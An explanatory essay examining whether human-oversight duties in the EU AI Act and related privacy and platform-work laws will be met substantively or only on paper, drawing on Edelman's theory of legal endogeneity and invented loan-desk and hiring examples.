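# Will legal duties of human oversight over AI be met in form or in substance?

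## What human oversight laws demand, and what compliance in form only means

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), human oversight means that an organization assigns a person to monitor an AI system and to correct, overrule or stop it when needed. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, and legislators have wanted someone to be able to step in when the software goes wrong. The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Other laws in Europe, the United States and elsewhere contain related duties. An organization can appoint an overseer as the law requires, but that person may still never catch an error.

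Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score applicants for consumer loans and recommend approval or refusal. Bank policy requires an employee to confirm each refusal before it goes out. In one version of this example, the employee is Jonas, who has about a minute per case and confirms every refusal. The software can display the applicant's documents and the factors behind the score, but the bank has switched that view off because it slowed the team down. If Jonas disagrees with a refusal, he cannot grant the loan himself and can only refer the case to a committee, which usually sides with the system. Each referral also counts against his team's processing target.

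In the other version, the employee is Petra, who has the same job title and software. She has twenty minutes per case, sees the documents and the factors, and may phone the applicant. Last month she noticed that one refusal was based on a debt owed by a different person with the same name, and she granted the loan on her own authority. She reverses about one refusal in twenty, and most of those borrowers repay.

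The bank's compliance file is the same in both versions. It contains an oversight policy, a letter appointing the reviewer, a certificate from a one-day course and, under each refusal sent, a name, a date and the words "reviewed and confirmed". Petra's reversals don't appear in the file because it covers refusals, and those applicants got their loans. An inspector could tell the two desks apart by comparing the system's recommendations with the bank's final decisions, but the bank can complete the file without that comparison.

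Compliance structures are the policies, offices, procedures, training courses and records that an organization sets up in response to a law, whether or not they work. Jonas's bank has such a structure, but its compliance is symbolic, meaning that the structure signals obedience to the law and does little for the law's purpose. Compliance is substantive when the organization achieves that purpose, which for human oversight is to detect and correct wrong or harmful outputs. Jonas is a nominal reviewer, a person with a formal place in the decision process who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change its results. This does not require bad faith, and his managers may sincerely believe that they have installed a safeguard.

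Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is a different problem, and more time would not necessarily fix it. Even with all of Petra's time and powers, Jonas may still go along with the score because he trusts it too much.

### What Article 14 requires of the system

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Here a software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The oversight duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include software that assesses the creditworthiness of private individuals in that class, but not software that assesses only companies. The classification depends on what the system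 is for, so putting Jonas or Petra at the end of the process doesn't change it. The Commission states expressly that a provider cannot take a system out of the class simply by requiring human involvement.

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with suitable interface tools where these help. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the product, as with the display of factors that Jonas's bank switched off, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as giving every reviewer the applicant's documents. Recital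 73, an explanatory paragraph of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the built-in measures should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that the system itself cannot override.

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 then lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The abilities look like this at the loan desk:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A reviewer would need to know, for instance, that the system copes badly with seasonal income, and would need some way to see that refusals had doubled since Monday.
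- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The paragraph singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, and the loan system is one. Awareness is all that this point mentions. A warning on the screen might arguably satisfy it, whether or not the warning changes what reviewers do.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for the purpose. A score of 412 means little to someone who does not know whether it expresses a probability of default or a rank among applicants.
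- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Petra does this with her signature.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. This fits a machine better than a loan desk, but a bank can also suspend scoring and send applications to staff.

Jonas and Petra use identical software, so if the provider has supplied all five abilities to Petra's bank, it has also supplied them to Jonas's and met Article 14 equally well in both cases. Jonas's screen has an override button, but what happens after he presses it depends on his bank.

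Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the only case in which Article 14 requires a person to confirm each output. The bank's rule that somebody sign every refusal is closer to what Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has led organizations to do, because that article concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

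Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base a general account of human involvement on this difference. A person can act as a gate, so that nothing leaves the process until they act, or as a switch, so that the process runs by itself but they can redirect it. Jonas is a perfectly reliable gate, but Baum and Laux classify oversight as the switch's role. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without judgment is therefore not an overseer, even if the process can't issue a decision without the click. This is a taxonomy, not an interpretation of the Act's terms, so a court need not follow it, but it fits the word "effectively" better than a reading under which Jonas would count as an overseer.

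Petra is both a gate and an overseer. Baum and Laux allow this combination but consider it a design problem, because a person who keeps a process moving all day may lose the detachment needed to judge it. As one remedy, they suggest adding a second, independent overseer who looks at aggregate patterns instead of single cases. At Jonas's bank, this person would notice fairly soon that the desk had never reversed anything.

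### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The two desks differ under Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". On an ordinary reading, Jonas's bank breaks this rule. Jonas has a training certificate and may well be competent, but he has no authority to grant a loan, and one minute without documents is hard to describe as support. A bank that complies only symbolically therefore runs a legal risk under the Act, and the size of that risk depends on whether anyone checks more than the paperwork.

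Much of what an inspector would look for there is easy to supply on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes compliance teams that point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies the duty to assign oversight. A chart can show that the bank gave somebody the job, but it doesn't show the caseload or what happens to an employee who disagrees with the system.

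Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. They may decide how to organize their own resources to carry out the oversight measures, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits caseloads or sets a minimum time per case. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. The Act deems a financial institution to have met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law. This exception does not cover the choice of overseers, so a bank must still choose reviewers who have competence and authority, and give them support.

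Deployers must keep the system-generated logs under their control, normally for at least six months. Those logs could expose Jonas's desk, because the system's recommended refusals would exactly match the refusal letters sent over the same six months. But the paragraph on logs doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

A related rule on training shows how rewording a duty can move it toward form. Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Under the EU's 2026 revision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures that support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. An organization can now meet this duty by holding a suitable course, whatever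 the staff learn from it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still meet the stricter requirement of competence in Article 26.

### When the duties begin

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed both dates and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national supervisory authorities. The European Parliament had approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The regulation did not change the text of the two oversight articles.

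| Group of systems | Typical examples | Oversight duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists | Consumer credit scoring, selection of job applicants, admission to education, eligibility for public benefits, assistance with asylum applications | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I: AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment | Medical devices, laboratory diagnostic tests | From 2 August 2028 |
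| Older systems intended for public authorities | A benefits system already on the market when the duties start | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | A credit-scoring product already on the market when the duties start | Only after a significant change in design |

The amendment moved industrial machinery, previously an obvious example for Annex I, to a part of that annex where the oversight articles do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council's list of provisions for this purpose includes the section containing Article 14 but omits Article 26.

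The last row of the table matters for the bank because, under the amended Article 111 as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before that date can keep selling more units afterward without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and have no duties to its reviewer under Article 26. Lenders do update their scoring models, though, so much will depend on which updates count as significant design changes.

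As of December 2026, no organization has to comply with Article 14 yet, so nobody can observe compliance, no authority can find a breach and no court can say what "effectively" requires. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission announces further guidelines on the requirements themselves and on the obligations of providers and deployers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already issued a guide to Article 14. Companies are preparing too, but what they do before the deadline is weak evidence of what loan desk staff will do three years after it.

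For now, only indirect evidence is available on whether organizations will meet these duties in form or in substance. Earlier laws on employment discrimination and privacy also imposed broadly worded duties, and researchers have studied for decades how organizations responded. A few oversight duties are already in force, and courts and regulators have ruled on some of them. Researchers have also run experiments in which people review algorithmic recommendations that contain known errors. All of this evidence is imperfect, because a company's equal-opportunity office does different work from a loan desk, the duties already in force are worded differently from Article 14, and volunteers in experiments have no processing targets to meet.

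### Three tests

To compare evidence of such different kinds, it helps to put the same three tests to each case.

The existence test is whether the compliance structure exists: a policy, a named reviewer, training, and a working override button. An inspector can determine this from documents. Both desks pass this test.

The capacity test is whether the reviewer can intervene. It covers the reviewer's skill, the time and information available for each case, and above all whether the reviewer's disagreement changes the decision. Petra passes this test, but Jonas does not. Documents help less here, because a job description can grant a power that the processing target makes unusable in practice. Somebody has to watch the work or follow a few disagreements through to the final decision.

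Oversight passes the outcome test if decisions are better than those the system would have produced alone. A reviewer can pass the capacity test and still fail this one. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals, and 60 of them are mistaken because the applicant would have repaid. Jonas reverses none, so 60 errors remain. Petra reverses 50, of which 40 were mistaken refusals and 10 were sound. That leaves 20 mistaken refusals and adds 10 bad loans, for 30 errors in all. A third reviewer, Emil, has Petra's powers but chooses 50 refusals to reverse no more accurately than chance. About 3 of them will be mistaken and 47 sound, so he leaves about 57 mistaken refusals and adds about 47 bad loans, which raises the total from 60 errors to about 104.

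Petra and Emil each change or reject 5 per cent of the outputs they review, so their override rates are the same, but one of them halves the errors while the other adds to them. A rate of zero could come from an inattentive reviewer or from a system that made no mistakes that month. The simple count also gives a wrongly refused family the same weight as a defaulted loan. Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a regulator applying it would presumably give the refused family more weight than the bank's credit department would.

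The three tests correspond roughly to the distinctions that Baum and Laux draw between having a position in the process, having a real capacity to intervene from it, and substantially reducing risk. They concede that the last is hard to pin down because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". It is also hard to measure in lending, because the bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if Petra grants the loan. We know that she missed 20 mistaken refusals only because the example says so. A real bank would have to estimate the number, either by granting a small random sample of the loans that the system would refuse, or by adding prepared cases with a known error to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

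## How organizations come to define the laws that bind them

The AI Act doesn't require Jonas's bank to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. But someone at the bank, probably in the legal or compliance department, must still decide what "competence", "authority" and "support" mean at a loan desk. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how courts can come to adopt companies' own decisions about what counts as compliance. She called this process legal endogeneity, in which the law takes part of its meaning from the organizations it regulates.

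Edelman developed the theory from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids American employers to discriminate by race, sex and some other characteristics. Nearly all companies now have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities are still underrepresented at work, especially in senior positions, and tend to earn less. Edelman (2016) argued in *Working Law* that these gaps persist partly because of how companies, their advisers and eventually judges came to understand compliance with Title VII.

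### From an ambiguous statute to a court ruling

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes the process in six stages, then applies them to privacy law. The process begins with ambiguous law. Congress passed Title VII to promote equal opportunity at work, but did not define discrimination or specify how a court should recognize it. Employers therefore had a duty but no sure way of knowing whether they were meeting it.

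Human resources managers, company lawyers and consultants then turned that uncertain obligation into a problem that a company could work on. In Edelman's account, they defined the problem as the risk of a lawsuit rather than bias itself. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), a review of Edelman's book, the sociologist Frank Dobbin notes that executives understood little of the legal detail, so experts could exaggerate the danger and sell remedies for it.

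Those remedies were compliance structures: anti-discrimination policies, diversity offices, training and complaint procedures. They spread as professionals told colleagues at other companies what they had done. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, tracked one of them, the formal grievance procedure for non-union employees, across 52 organizations. She used event-history analysis, a statistical method for explaining when something happens, to study when employers adopted the procedure. She concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s set off its spread by making arbitrary management look illegitimate. The sample is small, and the timing of adoption can't show whether the procedures helped employees.

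Once a company has such a procedure, most of the law's practical application happens inside it. An employee who believes her manager passed her over because she is a woman goes first to a diversity officer, who may ask for proof and hand the matter to an internal review team. The review resembles a court case without most of a court's protections, and the people interpreting the law work for the company. In this process, called managerialization, the company recasts a legal duty in terms of management aims such as efficiency and risk reduction. For example, a discrimination claim could end with a recommendation that two colleagues communicate better.

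If the employee sues anyway, the company's lawyers use the procedure in its defense. Edelman called this mobilization, and Waldman describes three effects: some employees never sue, people in general come to see the structures as signs of fairness, and the remaining lawsuits focus on procedures instead of discrimination. According to Dobbin, even employees' own lawyers in Edelman's data advise them to drop a case when the employer points to a diversity program.

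The last stage is deference, in which a court infers compliance from the presence of a structure without seriously examining whether it works. Judges first mention that an employer has a complaint procedure, later treat the procedure as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and eventually some treat its existence as enough. By then, a statute about equal treatment has a new legal test, with much of its content supplied by employers. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, looked for this progression in court opinions.

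### Why each ruling produces more of the same

When a court rules for an employer because it had a certain procedure, lawyers also change the advice they give to other employers. Suppose a complaint procedure costs a company $40,000 a year, and losing a discrimination suit would cost it $1 million. Its lawyers put the yearly chance of losing such a suit at 5 per cent without the procedure and 3 per cent with it. The expected saving is $20,000 a year, so the company doesn't adopt the procedure. Then a court rules for a competitor because it had a similar procedure, and the lawyers lower their second estimate to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving rises to $45,000, which is more than the procedure costs, so the company adopts it.

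After enough companies have made the same calculation, an employer without a procedure begins to look careless. The next judge sees that nearly every respectable employer has one and finds it easier to credit the practice again. If the chance of losing without a procedure rises to 8 per cent, the saving from adopting one grows to $75,000. These invented figures would be the same whether the procedure prevented discrimination or merely impressed judges.

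Selective settlement strengthens the loop. Dobbin explains that lawyers who defend corporations expect to return to court repeatedly, so they settle quickly when a case might set a precedent favoring employees and keep fighting when it might set one favoring employers. As a result, the published rulings that everyone else learns from are a skewed sample of the disputes.

### Ceremony, imitation and two kinds of decoupling

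Edelman built on an older idea about organizations. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support. But following them to the letter may interfere with daily business, so organizations let practice differ from the formal structure and avoid inspecting it too closely. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell added an account of why organizations in the same field grow alike. Governments and other powerful bodies put pressure on them, they copy one another when they are unsure what to do, and their professionals share the same training and networks. These ideas help to explain how grievance procedures spread. Edelman's most original step, in Dobbin's judgment, was to trace influence in the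 other direction, from management back into law.

The gap that Meyer and Rowan described is called decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of it, a gap between policy and practice and a gap between means and ends. If the loan desk's policy requires reviewers to read the applicant's documents and Jonas never opens them, the gap is between policy and practice. Emil, the reviewer who reverses refusals no more accurately than chance, may read every document and follow every step. In that case the gap is between means and ends, because he follows the policy but it doesn't produce better decisions.

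Bromley and Powell consider the means–ends gap the more common and consequential of the two today, because outside pressure increasingly forces organizations to do what their policies say. They base this conclusion on a review of existing research, not a count of organizations. When it is hard to see whether a practice achieves its purpose, they expect organizations to build more internal systems to monitor it, reform themselves endlessly and draw resources away from their main goals. This is hard to see in lending, because most mistaken refusals stay hidden.

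An inspector who watches Jonas work for a morning will discover that he ignores the policy, but could watch Emil for a month and record full compliance. Asking Emil for longer written justifications might make matters worse, because he would have less time for his cases.

### Conditions that favor the process

Edelman did not suppose that organizations would come to define every law as they had Title VII. *Let's Talk* (2019), an article that applies her work to financial regulation, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, the professionals who stand between a rule and the people who must follow it. These factors barely apply to a speed limit. Drivers know what 55 miles per hour means, a radar gun can measure their speed, and they don't need a consultant to comply.

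Waldman adds that even clear rules can produce empty compliance if they prescribe a process. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match is fairly precise, for example, but two hurried officers could each click "confirm" and leave a record of a verification that neither really carried out.

The oversight duties meet all three conditions. Article 14 does not define "effectively", and there is no agreed measure of how safe an overseen system must be. Law firms, consultants and standards bodies are already interpreting the duties for everyone else. The theory is therefore reasonable to try on AI oversight, though meeting its conditions does not show that the process has begun.

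Dobbin suggests that the pattern may extend well beyond employment. Other researchers have used the theory to study insider trading and restaurant hygiene. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and corporations responded with ethics codes that regulators endorsed. Companies had hired consultants to draft the codes, and the consultants wrote uniform guidelines that, in Dobbin's view, had no force.

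### Lobbying, capture, evasion and rival explanations

Companies can also weaken a law by lobbying for a milder text. *Let's Talk* separates this influence, which comes before enactment, from the influence companies exert afterward by interpreting and implementing the law. The EU's 2026 rewording of its AI literacy duty was a legislative change that made compliance easier. That alone doesn't make it an example of endogeneity, but it would be one if lawmakers had taken their idea of sufficient training from what companies were already doing.

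Legal endogeneity differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, because it can occur without compromised officials. Dobbin stresses that even liberal judges accepted employers' structures as evidence of good intentions. The two can overlap because, as Waldman notes, some judges and legislators come from industry or once represented it, but replacing them with people without such ties would not end legal endogeneity.

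The theory also does not require companies to knowingly hide a failure to comply with the law. Some executives do adopt structures with no intention of changing how they hire, but others reach the same result without planning to. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. The gap at Jonas's bank could be unplanned, since one department writes the policy, another sets the processing target, and nobody compares them.

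Several rival explanations are harder to rule out because they predict some of the same outcomes. American employees lost ground in court partly because judges trusted grievance procedures, but Dobbin lists other changes: courts increasingly required proof of intentional discrimination, allowed employers to impose private arbitration and refused to let employees sue as a group. An employer with a diversity office could have won for any of these reasons, so a researcher has to separate the office's effect from the effects of these changes before attributing the win to it.

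*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts that managerialization often harms equality at work but holds that it need not. It attributes the frequent harm to a deeper cause, the combined logics of market capitalism and liberal legality. At the loan desk, this would mean that competition on cost shortens review time whatever the compliance department believes. Clearer guidance on Article 26 would then help less than Edelman's theory suggests.

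Regulators may also play a larger part than the six stages suggest. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended rules together. This is a serious possibility for the AI Act, because the Commission is writing guidelines and Spain's agency has already issued one, well before any case has reached a court. Companies may still influence such guidance, but a regulator that publishes first does more than approve what they already do.

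Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question the assumption behind much of this research that policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If legislators mainly wanted to reassure the public that a human remains in charge, a nominal reviewer would not defeat their purpose. The budget and powers they give inspectors are probably better evidence of what they wanted than the law's preamble.

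Visible structures can also do some good. A reviewer appointed for appearances may still insist on doing the job. Waldman grants that a non-discrimination policy may be a first step toward changing a company's habits, and Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, treats it as an open question under what conditions symbolic structures might become effective.

### What the theory predicts for AI oversight

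The theory is useful here only if evidence could show that it is wrong. Each stage yields a prediction about organizations that oversee AI, and certain observations would count against that prediction.

| Stage | Prediction for AI oversight | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous law | Banks with similar systems give reviewers very different caseloads and powers, and each bank describes its arrangement as effective. | Similar banks independently choose similar, demanding arrangements, or official guidance sets minimums that leave little to interpret. |
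| Framing by professionals | Legal memos and training courses say more about fines and records than about finding wrong decisions. | Most advisers tell clients to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. |
| Spread of structures | Policies, appointment letters and short courses spread faster than lower caseloads or tests with planted errors. | Costly measures spread just as fast, and companies abandon cheap ones that fail in trials. |
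| Managerialization | When review slows the work, managers protect the processing target and treat reversals as a cost. | Managers who discover missed errors give reviewers more time and accept lower output. |
| Use in disputes | A company facing a complaint points to the reviewer's signature and training, not to what the reviewer examined. | Companies defend decisions with case notes and measured error rates. |
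| Deference | As oversight structures become common, courts and authorities increasingly accept them without asking about time, authority or results. | Authorities penalize organizations with complete files and powerless reviewers, and continue to do so once such files are standard. |

Banks will write policies and appoint reviewers whether or not they take oversight seriously, so a rising number of policies is weak evidence by itself. A bank's choices when careful review slows output are better evidence, because Petra's twenty minutes per case cost the bank more than Jonas's one minute.

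Some of the predictions can also hold while others fail. If the first five hold but courts and authorities refuse to defer to organizations, many organizations would comply only symbolically, and they would be breaking the law because its meaning would not have changed. Full legal endogeneity requires that deference, which is the last stage. Until the AI Act's duties begin, evidence of it can come only from older laws that already govern automated decisions.

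### A law that requires the structure itself

Title VII never required grievance procedures. Employers adopted them in response to the law, and courts had to take a further step to treat them as evidence that no discrimination had occurred. The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight directly. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it could make symbolic compliance easier or harder.

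Articles 14 and 26 could make it easier for a structure to be accepted as compliance, because the structure is now part of the duty. In most Title VII cases, an employer that discriminated has broken the law however good its complaint procedure is, so a judge can at least in principle compare the procedure with the result. Articles 14 and 26 do not ban wrong refusals in the same way, so when Petra misses 20 of them, her bank has not breached either article for that reason alone. Laws on discrimination and data protection may still help the applicant, but an inspector enforcing the oversight duty would look for an overseer, and both banks have one. Inspectors might therefore accept these structures from the first inspection, whereas American courts took decades to accept theirs.

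The opposite argument is that a law requiring a structure can also set a standard for its quality. The AI Act has wording about the quality of oversight in both articles, whereas Title VII has none about the quality of a grievance procedure. An applicant's lawyer who relied on Article 26 would not have to prove that a refusal was wrong or that anyone intended harm. Showing that Jonas had no power to change the refusal should be enough.

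This second argument is stronger on the law's wording, though it rests more on "authority" and "support" in Article 26 than on "effectively", which concerns the provider's design and doesn't cover Jonas's caseload.

The American cases give some reason to doubt that wording will be enough. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court declined to treat the mere existence of a grievance procedure as protection against a sexual harassment claim. It indicated that the bank's position would have been stronger if the procedure had done more to encourage victims to come forward. In 1998 the Court made a defense available to employers that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had also unreasonably failed to use the remedies the employer provided. Both decisions contained a standard of quality, but according to Edelman, judges moved toward checking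 whether a procedure existed.

Organizations could likewise come to define "authority" if inspectors accept a job description as proof of it, and "competence" if inspectors accept a certificate from a one-day course.

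## Unclear wording, and the legal advantage of adding a human reviewer

The AI Act is one of several laws that give a person a role in automated decisions. These laws differ in how precisely they describe that role and in whether having such a person reduces the organization's legal obligations. Some impose an oversight duty, which requires a company that uses a certain kind of system to have someone oversee it. Others have an automation threshold, which means they apply only when a decision is wholly or largely automated, so a company that adds a human reviewer may not have to follow them. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose duties, so employing Jonas doesn't free his bank from them. Under a law with a threshold, employing him could save the bank the cost of complying, even if he never reversed a refusal.

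### How exactly the laws describe the reviewer's task

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

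Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. It sets no requirements for the reviewer's time, competence, information or authority. Courts and regulators have interpreted it as requiring more than it states, but a manager who read only the text could easily think that a signature was enough.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that human review also has two functions in this area of law. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. One employee's signature can serve both purposes. LOTI adds that the review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

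The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026. The old article largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. Organizations may now make most of these decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that for all other data, the change removes people's right to meaningful human involvement when computers make significant decisions about them.

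Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Jonas's involvement presumably isn't meaningful, but the only guidance on what the word means is a requirement to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a human meaningfully, so they could disqualify one-minute reviews or approve them. The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Jonas has such an opportunity because he can refer a case to a committee.

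California's privacy regulations describe the reviewer more fully. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Someone in Jonas's position would not meet the information and authority requirements. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

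Earlier drafts would have applied to many more systems. A 2023 proposal covered any technology that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", and its successor covered output that was a "key factor" in a human's decision, according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The final version exempts a decision even if the output is a key factor, as long as the reviewer meets the three conditions. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition after public comments, citing simpler implementation as one reason. It also deleted language from its risk assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement.

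The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through delivery apps, ride-hailing services and similar platforms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its oversight duty covers systems that support decisions as well as systems that take them, so a platform can't escape the duty by adding a human reviewer. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work, while the AI Act gives someone like Jonas no comparable protection.

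The directive also goes further on results, requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take corrective steps, which can include changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. A worker who asks for a review of such a decision must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

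| Law | Time | Competence | Information | Authority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (duty) | No minimum, only "necessary support" | Necessary competence and training | Output that the overseer can interpret | Necessary authority and the ability to override | Aim of preventing or minimising risks, with no measure |
| Platform Work Directive (duty) | No minimum per case, but enough staff and a two-week limit for replies | Necessary competence and training | Evaluation at least every two years | Power to override, with protection from retaliation | Corrective steps after certain findings |
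| GDPR, Article 22 (threshold) | None | None | None | None | None |
| UK Act (threshold) | None beyond "meaningful" | None beyond "meaningful" | Extent of profiling is relevant | None beyond "meaningful" | None |
| California regulations (threshold) | None in the definition | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Must be able to make or change the decision | None |

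None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or requires reviewers to catch a certain share of errors. Emil's reversals are no more accurate than chance, but he could still satisfy California's definition if he analyzed each file before deciding.

Legislators can also regulate results directly. Since 1 January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion, as Legal 500's *AI Governance In (and Beyond) Privacy* explains. Having a human reviewer sign each rejection should not help that employer much, because liability depends on the effect. But the Illinois law covers only discrimination, so it does not help an applicant whom the software rejected through an ordinary mistake.

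### One hiring system under a duty and under a threshold

Suppose a retail chain uses the same software to score job applicants in Germany and California, and rejects 6,000 people a year in each place. A recruiter who costs $50 an hour confirms the rejections. At 30 seconds each, this takes 50 hours and costs $2,500 a year in each place. At six minutes each, long enough to read the application and the reasons for the score, it costs $30,000.

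In Germany, the AI Act's oversight duties will apply to the chain once they begin, regardless of who makes the final decision. Article 26 will also require the chain to tell applicants that it uses the system. Having a recruiter spend only 30 seconds on each review would save $27,500 in wages but leave the chain in breach.

In California, if the chain used no recruiter, it would have to notify applicants before using the software, let them opt out or in some cases appeal to a human, and answer requests about how it used the software. Suppose compliance costs $80,000 a year. If a recruiter meets the definition of human involvement, the chain has none of these duties. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each applicant probably doesn't meet the definition, but the chain may claim that he does. Applicants then receive no notice, so they have less reason to complain.

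Suppose getting caught with a nominal reviewer would cost $500,000 in either place, and the yearly chance of getting caught is 8 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in California. All these figures are invented.

| Choice | Expected yearly cost in Germany (duty) | Expected yearly cost in California (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | An obvious breach | $80,000 for notices, opt-outs and requests |
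| Nominal reviewer | $2,500 + $40,000 = $42,500 | $2,500 + $10,000 = $12,500 |
| Careful reviewer | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The nominal reviewer costs more than the careful one in Germany but is the cheapest choice in California. The saving in wages is the same in both places, and nominal review is cheaper on average whenever the yearly chance of getting caught is below 5.5 per cent. A threshold tends to lower that chance because the company decides for itself that the law does not apply to it, and nobody else may find out that it made that decision. If the chance is 2 per cent, careful review is cheaper only if the loss from getting caught exceeds $1.375 million.

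The same table also supports an argument for thresholds. In California, careful review costs the chain $50,000 less than having no reviewer, so if the authorities reliably caught nominal reviews, the exemption would reward companies for reviewing properly.

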